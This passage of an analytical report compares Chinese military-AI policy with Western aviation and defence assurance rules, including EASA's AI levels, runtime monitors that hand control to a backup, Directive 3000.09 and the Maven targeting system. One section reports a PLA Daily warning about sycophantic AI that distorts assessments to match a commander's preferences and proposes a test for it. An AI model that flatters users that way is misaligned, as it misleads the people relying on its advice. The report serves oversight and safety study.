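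According to Lim, the Central Military Commission banned false reports in disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025, which warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Unlike a newspaper article, these regulations bind officers. Honest reports would help any agent that takes them as input.

### The warning about sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *PLA Daily* warned about it on 9 June 2026, as Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. *PLA Daily* blamed training methods and user feedback. People tend to reward answers they like, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please them.

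The article argued that a sycophantic model could reinforce a commander's prejudices, distort its assessments to support a choice the commander had already made, and omit alternatives. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and warned of miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

This objection to AI in command is serious because it affects the safeguard the newspaper relies on most, the commander's final decision. A commander can reject bad advice, but is unlikely to reject advice that agrees with what he or she already thinks. Leading instructions easily misled Aiwu's base model, which is a related weakness.

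*PLA Daily* called for action against the problem. Researchers can test any remedy by giving an agent the same battlefield reports three times and counting how often its recommendation changes: once with no hint of what the commander prefers, once with a commander who favours plan A and once with a commander who favours plan B. If the agent agrees with the commander each time, it makes the commander more confident without providing new information. A good remedy would make the agent less likely to change its advice to match the commander's preference, but it would still use real information from the commander. The test therefore also needs cases in which the commander knows something the reports leave out.

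### What China has told other governments

China made its first proposal on regulating military AI on 13 December 2021, at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. Xinhua (2021) quotes the disarmament ambassador, Li Song, as saying that it was also the first of its kind under that convention. The proposal, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), calls on countries to do several things that bear on human control:

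- keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, and try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time
- treat humans as finally responsible, and set up ways to hold them accountable
- train operators, and build in human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life
- avoid using technologies too early if they could have serious consequences

The first item is the most demanding, at least for weapons, because a person can't suspend a drone that has lost its radio link unless its designers programmed it to stop or return by itself. But the paper uses weaker wording for suspension ("efforts must be made") than for control ("must"), and it defines neither term.

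China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) goes further towards a definition by separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. This category is narrow because few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it. China's idea of control is therefore closer to supervision ("on the loop") than to approval of each action.

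The government repeated the main points in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The paper calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, so that they don't take unauthorised actions. The section on military AI leaves out the 2021 wording about suspension at any time. The omission is probably not a retreat, because the section cites the 2021 paper with approval. The section also mentions quality control, a system for responding to risks, and education in military ethics, but gives no details.

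The English version refers to China advancing "its military intelligence", which in context almost certainly means intelligentization, not spying.

Military spokesmen use similar language. In *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a March 2026 statement answering a question about the American armed forces, Jiang Bin of the defence ministry objected to letting AI "excessively influence" (过度影响) decisions about war and to giving algorithms power over life and death. The first objection is unusual because it could apply to an agent that only advises, but a designer would need to know how much influence is excessive.

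China and the United States have made one specific joint statement on the subject. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment with no means of checking whether either side keeps it. It also covers only the decision itself, so it would not rule out software that interprets missile warnings or drafts options for a leader, even though a false warning could strongly influence the decision.

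China has been less willing to sign documents from the international summits on responsible military AI. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the documents from Seoul in 2024 or A Coruña in 2026. This is weak evidence that China rejects human control, because it also objects to the forum. In the white paper, China calls for the United Nations to lead and argues that rules made by "certain country blocs" can't replace universal ones. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Zhu and Su (2023) accuse the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to build an advantage. Their complaint is close to the official one, though they were not writing for the government.

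### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The most detailed Chinese text on keeping AI under control is a civilian one, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released it on 15 September 2025, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. It isn't a binding regulation (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The regulator called it a "technical document" in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

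The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control and calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let a person shut a system down at once. Such a shutdown is useful when an agent sends commands to a vehicle, but does little when an agent advises a commander, because the harm comes from advice the commander has already believed.

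Other measures fit agents better. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of a system's life. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version, whoever installs the system should check outside tools for weaknesses, and operators should keep logs. Checking these tools matters more for an agent than for an ordinary chatbot. Logs would also help trace responsibility, as Li and Ji want.

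The framework notes that defects in a model with public weights can spread to everything built from it. Chinese military developers who start from Qwen, GLM or Llama face this risk. The only remedy the framework proposes is that someone should strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, and Sheehan and Singer rightly find this unsatisfying.

The framework seems to be meant for civilian developers. One of its countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. That makes sense for a public chatbot but would be an odd rule for a model that serves a missile force.

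The framework also grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely, and leaves each sector's regulator to adapt the grades. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States, and point out that standards for labelling AI-generated content are already in effect. They also judge that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

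### Civil aviation rules and test standards

The Civil Aviation Administration of China can enforce its rules because an airliner cannot enter service without its approval. Its airworthiness standard for large aeroplanes, CCAR-25, requires any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. The requirement applies whatever software the aircraft's systems use, so it would cover a language model. Meeting it with a language model in a critical role would be very hard, because nobody can yet show that hallucinations are that rare.

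The authority can write special conditions (专用条件) for a design that existing rules don't cover. It did this for EHang's EH216-S, a small passenger aircraft with no pilot on board, and certified the design in October 2023. The aircraft follows preset routes, so its approval is a precedent for certifying pilotless aircraft but not language models. An agent with any control over a civil aircraft would probably need its own special conditions.

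The authority has also issued opinions on "AI plus civil aviation" (人工智能+民航), which encourage airlines, airports and others to adopt AI. The opinions are industrial policy and do not set an airworthiness standard. A reader looking for a technical requirement can search the authority's special conditions and advisory circulars (咨询通告) for 适航 ("airworthiness") together with 人工智能 or 机器学习 ("machine learning"). Advisory circulars usually describe one acceptable way to meet a rule, so an applicant may propose another.

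In Chinese standards, the prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one and GJB a national military one. In 2025 China published GB/T 45288.2, a recommended standard for evaluating large models. A developer can cite it to show that a base model went through recognised tests, but the scores don't show how an agent built on that model will behave with tools, a memory and a mission. Many GJB standards are not public, so failing to find one for language models is weak evidence that the PLA has none.

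### Which texts cover a language model agent

| Text | Who must obey it | An agent that only advises | An agent that controls a weapon or vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PLA Daily* articles | Nobody directly | Covered by the argument about final authority | Covered, with room for delegated autonomy |
| 2021 position paper and 2025 white paper | Nobody; they declare policy | Covered only by general calls for prudence | Covered if it is part of a weapon |
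| 2024 statement with the United States | Nobody; it is a political commitment | Not covered, unless it takes over the nuclear decision | Covered only for nuclear use |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nobody; it guides standards and regulators | Logs and human decisions apply | Stop controls apply as well |
| 2023 rules on generative AI services | Companies serving the public in China | Not covered if it stays inside an organisation | Not covered on the same condition |
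| Civil airworthiness rules | Makers and operators of civil aircraft | Covered if it is installed as an aircraft system | Covered on civil aircraft |

The PLA also has internal orders and regulations that outsiders can't read, and these may cover agents in more detail than anything in the table. South China Morning Post reporter Stephen Chen opened the story about the virtual commander by saying that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Chen may have had an internal rule in mind but didn't name one. Until someone produces such a rule, it is safer to write that Chinese officials say AI must not replace commanders than that Chinese law forbids it.

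## What Western aerospace assurance demands

American and European airworthiness rules, like China's, require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable. Western regulators and manufacturers have spent decades developing a series of steps to show that a system meets this requirement. These steps work well for ordinary software, but they depend on engineers being able to write down exactly what the software should do and then identify the code that does it.

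### The traditional chain, step by step

Take the computer that moves an airliner's elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down.

1. In a hazard assessment, engineers list the computer's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong without warning. Pushing the nose down close to the ground could destroy the aircraft, so they class that failure as catastrophic.
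2. The class sets a failure target. For a catastrophic failure, it is less than one per billion flight hours on average.
3. The class also sets an assurance level for the software, which determines how much evidence the engineers must produce. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure normally gets level A, the strictest.
4. The engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for the computer and then for its software. They link each software requirement to the code that carries it out, and they have to justify or remove any code that no requirement calls for.
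5. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. A gap means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual target per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
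| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | Every decision, both ways |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set share of the code |
| None | None | E | Nothing |

The level A rule can be met with relatively few tests. Suppose a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition can change the result by itself.

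Showing by flying, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the billion-hour target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of nonstop flying by 10,000 aircraft. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from the failure rates of the parts and add independent backups. Backups don't help much against a software bug that every copy shares, so for software the engineers rely on the evidence from steps 4 and 5. The assurance level therefore reflects the care taken rather than a measured failure rate.

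The chain also depends heavily on its first step. Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that if a new flight-control function wrongly pushed the nose down, pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The function relied on a single sensor. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the sensor gave wrong readings and the pilots could not recover. The software met its requirements, so better testing against them would not have found the problem.

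### Where learned models break the chain

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one for aviation electronics, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting at the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), places the break at step 4. Training produces a learned model's detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace to what the aircraft needs.

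A neural network might be required to find the runway in a camera picture taken from five kilometres away in rain. An engineer can't point to the weights that meet this requirement, or identify weights that no requirement calls for.

Step 5 also loses most of its value. The code that runs such a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and processing one picture may execute nearly all of it. A team could therefore cover all of the code with a handful of pictures without learning how the network behaves in fog.

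The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that nobody can separate a learned model's behaviour from the data and training that produced it. Under an approach called learning assurance, it wants developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. In effect, the training set becomes part of the design, and leaving out a type of weather is a defect, as leaving out a line of code would be.

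### Why language models are a worse fit

A language model accepts almost any input, whereas a runway camera captures a limited range of scenes, which engineers can describe by distance, light and weather. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and there is no obvious scale for spacing out the tests.

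A pretrained language model's training data are also largely unknown to the people who adapt it. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets. A team that starts from Llama or Qwen can answer those questions about its own fine-tuning examples, but not about the trillions of tokens that Meta or Alibaba used to train the original model.

A language model's output can vary even when the prompt doesn't. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a growing line of research on this problem. It makes the strong claim that engineers cannot use the yes-or-no terms of classical safety work to assure a system that samples its outputs from a distribution. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE take the yes-or-no view that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That view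 is workable for a frozen network that always gives the same answer to the same picture. But a language model may answer differently when the wording of a question changes slightly, even with sampling turned off.

Current scores are also far from aviation's usual targets. *Pre-Flight* (2026) is a test of 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best model by July 2026 got 82.7% right, up from roughly 75% for the best in early 2025. The benchmark's figure for experts, around 95%, comes from a small quiz at a conference, so the gap between models and people is uncertain. Errors per question also can't be read as failures per flight hour, because a wrong answer may do no harm. Even a perfect score on 300 questions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 1%. *Pre-Flight* is intended for work that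 isn't safety-critical, which seems right.

An agent adds tools and memory to a language model, and Richard and colleagues pointed out that these can change after testing. Traditional assurance handles changes by repeating the affected steps, but it is designed for changes made by engineers, not by the software itself.

### What regulators and engineers have produced so far

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Language models | Agents |
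| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation over; not binding | Reportedly in scope, with strict limits | No separate treatment known; the levels of AI would apply |
| EASA's 2025 rule proposal | Not yet adopted | Left for later | Left for later |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Outside the first issue | Outside the first issue |
| FAA's roadmap | Version I, a plan | No approval method | No approval method |
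| Runtime monitors | In use for other complex software | Can limit a model's commands | Can limit actions that have a measurable boundary |
| European space handbook | Published guidance | Not named in its scope | Not named in its scope |

The traditional chain still works for software that a language model writes, because engineers can trace, read and test the code like any other. Similarly, under EASA's approach, an AI tool used by an aviation company may not need its own approval if people or other software fully and independently check its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, someone has to show that the tool is good enough for the risk. The easiest way to bring a language model into aviation is to have all its output independently checked, though this gives up much of the labour saving.

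### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the person who uses it. Its levels resemble the three degrees of authority, with an extra level at the bottom.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Nearest degree of authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | None |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information, analyse it or decide | Advises |
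| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Acts under supervision |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Acts alone |

EASA considers how much harm a failure could do as well as the system's level, and asks for evidence in proportion to that harm. A level 1 system that gives a pilot a wrong altitude could be more dangerous than a level 3 system that sorts baggage. EASA also says that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and expects applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. An applicant who leaves every hard case to a busy pilot would have trouble showing this.

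EASA uses the concept paper to work out its ideas before making rules. It published Issue 02, which covers levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit rules and facts), and took comments until 12 August. EASA's announcement doesn't mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that Issue 03 covers them and allows a cautious route for ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. The paper itself is the better source for the exact limits.

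According to the same post, the paper offers a substitute for tracing each behaviour to a requirement. The developer describes the conditions that the AI must handle, called its operational design domain, and shows that the AI performs well under them. For a runway camera, the description could be a table of distances, approach angles, light levels and kinds of weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes such a table because EASA's guidance doesn't tell developers how to write the description.

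It's hard to see what columns the table would have for a language model. A designer could restrict the model to a few tasks, a fixed format and one set of manuals, as some of the better systems already do. But two questions on the same manual can differ in ways that no table captures, and the model may answer one correctly and the other wrongly.

The post also describes a proposal to give credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its developer could meet an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would be a real change, because traditional certification is mostly based on what happens when a system breaks. It would suit a tool such as a readback checker, which could catch mistakes that now go unnoticed. However, a developer would have to measure the benefit before the system is in use, and false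 alarms could cancel it out. The paper proposes to address this with "shadow operations", in which systems process real traffic but nobody acts on the results.

The formal rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. The EASA page for the proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to all of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with the right answers attached, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without them. Generative AI, which includes language models, is to come later.

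AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aerodromes. The article also covers an EASA conference with a session on language model research and a contest between AI systems, in which reaching the final does not amount to approval. One finalist, FOR-DEC AI, helps a cockpit crew organise information and compare options, and its makers stress that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

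### ARP6983/ED-324 and the FAA

Regulators usually set a goal and let industry bodies write a detailed method for meeting it. For machine learning, that method is to be ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. It would supplement the existing standards and cover only a system's "machine learning constituent", which is the model together with the processing its data need. Engineers would still apply the usual hazard assessment and software rules to the rest of the system.

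The first issue is deliberately narrow. As SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft in August 2025, it applies only to models that learned from labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, so an applicant could not use it for a system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which both matter a lot for an agent that reads outside messages and advises a person.

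Language models fall outside this scope. They first learn by predicting the next token in large amounts of unlabelled text, and developers often refine them with reinforcement learning, which the committee has deferred to a later issue. A small classifier trained on labelled radio exchanges, like the one in the readback checker SCOPE, would fit much better.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on ED-324 in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and at the time it hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of what reinforcement learning would need all have a target of June 2027. The committee hasn't listed a standard for language models among its projects, so one is probably years away.

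The FAA's published work is less advanced. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, still marked Version I, the FAA acknowledged that the aviation industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The roadmap sets principles and priorities for finding one. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA puts learned AI first because an inspector can at least examine the version that will fly.

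The main American addition in 2026 is the research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which evaluates methods of verifying AI for jobs such as flight control and collision avoidance. It came out in June, but the research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, before agents were common. The report is evidence of what researchers think might work, but it does not change any rules.

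Researchers in the United States have also explored a more general approach, in which a developer argues for three properties instead of completing the long list of required activities. The developer must have defined the right behaviour, the system must show that behaviour in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system must be harmless. The researchers have so far applied this approach mainly to neural networks trained on labelled examples. For a language model, the third property would be the hardest to show. A model that summarises maintenance logs can also write poems, computer code and convincing false logs, and the developer would have to argue that none of these unneeded abilities could do harm.

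### Monitors that hand control to a simpler system

Another approach accepts that nobody can fully verify the clever part, and puts verifiable software around it. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and it works in a loop:

1. The complex system, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts whether the command would keep the aircraft inside a safe boundary.
3. If it would, the command goes through.
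4. If it wouldn't, a switch gives control to a simpler backup, which might climb, brake or hold position.
5. The complex system gets control back once the monitor finds that it is safe.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note in work on autonomous aircraft that a system's architecture affects how engineers can assure it. In this design, assurance depends mostly on the monitor, the switch and the backup, all of which can be ordinary software with traced requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a related idea as a way to certify neural networks.

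If a model proposes a dangerous command once every 100 hours, the monitor and backup together can fail on at most one in ten million of those commands to keep the rate to one accident per billion hours. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors. If both use the same camera, fog could mislead them at the same time, and the calculation no longer holds.

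The monitor must also act early. A drone flying at 15 metres a second needs about 23 metres to brake. If detection and switching take half a second, it travels another 7.5 metres first, so the monitor has to step in at least 30 metres from an obstacle. Setting the boundary further out adds safety but also causes more interruptions, which was the problem with the one-step filter for small drones.

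This is the most promising method available for a language model that picks waypoints, and the geometric check in *SAGE-LLM* is a simple version of it. The method offers little for a staff agent, because software can calculate the distance to a power line but not whether a report omits a fact that would have changed a commander's mind.

### The European space handbook

European space agencies and companies write common standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) covers supervised and unsupervised learning, including the selection and checking of data, and the training, testing and use of models inside a "safety cage", conventional software that contains a learned model. The foreword describes the handbook as supporting material for the standards, so a project can use its advice but is not required to follow it.

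That may change. A late-2025 chart of the body's documents (ECSS, 2025) lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation". The letters ST mark a standard, which a customer can write into a contract. The chart doesn't make clear how far along the standard is. Spacecraft have no equivalent of an airliner's type certificate, so the customer, such as a space agency, usually decides which standards apply. Western experiments with language models in orbit can therefore go ahead without waiting for this standard.

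### Directive 3000.09

Civil rules don't bind armed forces, which approve their own aircraft and weapons. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

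The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the process, but imposed no major new limits.

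In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the 2023 text by 3 September, 90 days later, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, so a reader should check the department's directives website before calling the 2023 text current.

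Whether the directive covers an agent depends on what the agent does. A language model that chose targets and launched drones without further approval would meet the definition, but a staff agent that ranked targets for an officer would not, even if the officer accepted every suggestion.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people read the definition too narrowly, as if only drones and missiles could be weapons. They want the update to also name the software that directs those weapons. This is persuasive, because the decision to strike may happen in that software. But they word the change in two ways. Their formal definition covers an agent that can select and engage targets by itself, while a later sentence includes any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could describe one that schedules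 fuel deliveries. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul, and points out that people already confuse autonomous weapons with "agentic warfare".

If the battalion staff agent, or an American equivalent, only summarised reports, neither CSIS version would clearly cover it. General policies on AI and testing would then have to cover this use, which is the most likely military use of language models.

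### Testing guidance, GenAI.mil and JSP 936

The Pentagon has published guidance on testing AI, though less of it concerns language models. In December 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released a toolkit to help project teams identify and reduce the risks of generative AI. The same month, the department issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which means trying them in realistic conditions with the troops who will use them. The manual could cover a language model agent inside a major programme, but a chatbot that the department buys as a service for office work is less likely to undergo such testing.

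Then, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The services still run their own tests, but fewer independent specialists now review them.

The use of language models has spread quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model, to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. A month later, Hegseth's AI strategy called for new commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a project on agents for battle management and decision support. Thirty days is enough time to run benchmark questions and look for obvious security holes. But it is very little time for trials with working staffs, and the next model may arrive before anyone has written up the results.

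*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on newer Pentagon guidance, which took effect on 8 September 2026. The guidance covers the use of AI to help write software. It is easy to mistake for testing guidance, but it does not address the evidence needed before a commander relies on a language model.

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024. It is a directive that defence teams must follow, and it sets out how to apply the ministry's five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. Each main defence organisation must also have a senior officer answerable for responsible AI.

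JSP 936 applies to AI in general, from office software to weapons, so it covers the advisory agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It sets no required level of performance for them, so two teams could both follow it and accept quite different error rates, as long as each could justify its choice. Rules on airworthiness and weapons safety still apply, so an agent that flew a British military aircraft would have to meet those as well.

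### Maven and the school in Minab

American practice has moved faster than any of these documents. The Pentagon set up an autonomous warfare group in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS reports that the 2027 budget request was roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed a full Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

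The most important system in use is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and process targets. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. This is strong evidence of adoption and would put Maven on the top rung of the ladder from proposal to routine use, but it doesn't show that the system is safe.

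By then the US military was already using Maven in combat. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that to check each target, because many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before. With 50 teams, each would have had an average of 72 minutes per target. The number of reviewers and the time they spent would be a much better measure of human control than the number of strikes.

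One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but that doesn't show what Claude did, if anything, in this strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. Even if both statements are true, the software may still have influenced that decision.

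The explanations are also compatible. If the records still showed a building's former use, software could have retrieved them correctly and passed the error on. A reviewer could then have trusted the result because the system was usually right. In that case, Palantir could fairly say that the software worked as designed, much as the 737 MAX software did.

Investigators could separate these causes if the system logged the date of each image and record, the software's recommendation and displayed confidence, any warning on the screen, and how long the reviewer looked before approving. They could then show the same material to other officers, with and without the recommendation, and count how many noticed that the building was a school.

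## How Chinese published work measures up against Western assurance

A fair comparison between China and the West sets research papers against research papers, rules against rules, and fielded systems against fielded systems. Comparisons often mix these categories. A Chinese journal paper will look careless beside the rules for certifying a European airliner, as will American conduct in a war beside a Chinese position paper on human control.

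The last of these comparisons is barely possible, because no public record describes a Chinese command agent in service in enough detail to compare it with Maven. The table below therefore has no column for Chinese military practice. "Not found" means that the public documents do not mention an item, though it may still exist.

| | Chinese papers | Chinese rules | Western papers | Western civil rules | Western military practice |
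| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Usually stated, often broadly | Civil approval covers a particular aircraft design | Usually stated, often broadly | EASA wants a described operating domain | Directive 3000.09 covers weapons; Britain's JSP 936 covers AI in general |
| Hazard analysis | Lists of risks; full analysis not found | Compulsory for civil aircraft; voluntary risk grades elsewhere | Full analysis not found for language model agents | Compulsory; sets the failure target | A Pentagon toolkit helps teams list risks |
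| Data control | Some teams publish data; most military data is secret | Voluntary advice on training data | Some teams publish data, code and logs | EASA asks how developers chose and labelled data | Not found for commercial base models |
| Performance evidence | Win rates, expert scores and times, from few trials | A recommended standard tests base models, not agents | Game scores and expert marks, from few trials | Down to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | A manual for operational tests; results for agents not found |
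| Robustness | A few tests | Voluntary checks of outside tools | A few tests | Evidence across the whole operating domain | Results for agents not found |
| Human oversight | Often named, seldom tested | Policy statements; voluntary guidance | Often named, seldom tested | EASA expects proof that the person's role is realistic | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons |
| Runtime limits | *SAGE-LLM* tests one on a simulated drone | Voluntary circuit breakers | A docking experiment tests one | Monitors can limit complex software | Weapons need clear ways to switch functions off |
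| Independent review | Journal reviewers; outside testers not found | The aviation authority, for civil aircraft | Journal reviewers; outside testers not found for language model agents | The aviation authority | Test offices, one of them cut by about half |
| Incident reporting | Not found | Compulsory in civil aviation; not found for military agents | Not found | Compulsory in civil aviation | Not found for agents |

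The Chinese and Western papers are much alike, and both differ far more from any country's civil aviation rules than from each other. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, supports the first point. It discusses an American planning agent and the Chinese test *WGSR-Bench* together, and concludes that researchers still judge such systems mostly by tactical success and not by the legal and ethical limits they should respect.

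The Chinese rules column mixes binding and voluntary texts, so a filled cell doesn't necessarily mean that developers have to comply with anything. The text closest to command agents, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), is voluntary. It came into force in November 2025 as a group standard, which a professional society issues for anyone who wants to adopt it. Its title and opening chapters concern the wargame's architecture, and readers would need to check whether later chapters set any tests for the agents that play it.

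### An audit of a Chinese wargame agent

The wargame agent that Wang and colleagues built at the Institute of Automation is a good one to audit because they published detailed results. A Western civil assessor has no authority over a wargame, so suppose that someone wants to use the agent for real planning and asks the assessor what evidence that would require.

| The assessor asks for | The abstract, captions and result tables supply | Still to find |
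| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Large wargames: one main scenario and three other maps | Users and tasks outside the game |
| Hazard analysis | Nothing | Harmful outputs, and how bad each would be |
| Data control | The model's sampling settings | The exact model version and the contents of its memory |
| Performance evidence | Win rates against three programs, playing both sides | The number of games, margins of error and results against people |
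| Robustness | Results on the three other maps | Results with missing or false reports |
| Human oversight | Examples of the agent explaining its plans | A person who approves the plans, and a test of whether the explanations help |
| Runtime limits | A cap on the length of each answer | Software that blocks orders outside set bounds |
| Independent review | Acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal | Testers from outside the institute, which also runs the game platform |
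| Incident reporting | Replays of games, and the model's own summary of a defeat | A log of errors and what the team did about them |

The empty hazard row matters most, because until someone fills it, nobody has decided what counts as a failure. The agent lost 19% of its games on the main map, but losing a game is a poor definition of failure, because the agent may have lost some games to an opponent's good play and won others despite giving an order that would be disastrous outside the game. An assessor would want the team to define such orders first and then search the game records for them.

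The agent's memory also complicates assessment. A pair of replays shows the agent playing more cautiously after several rounds of learning from its defeats. That is useful in a wargame, but an assessor would need to know which version of the agent produced the win rates.

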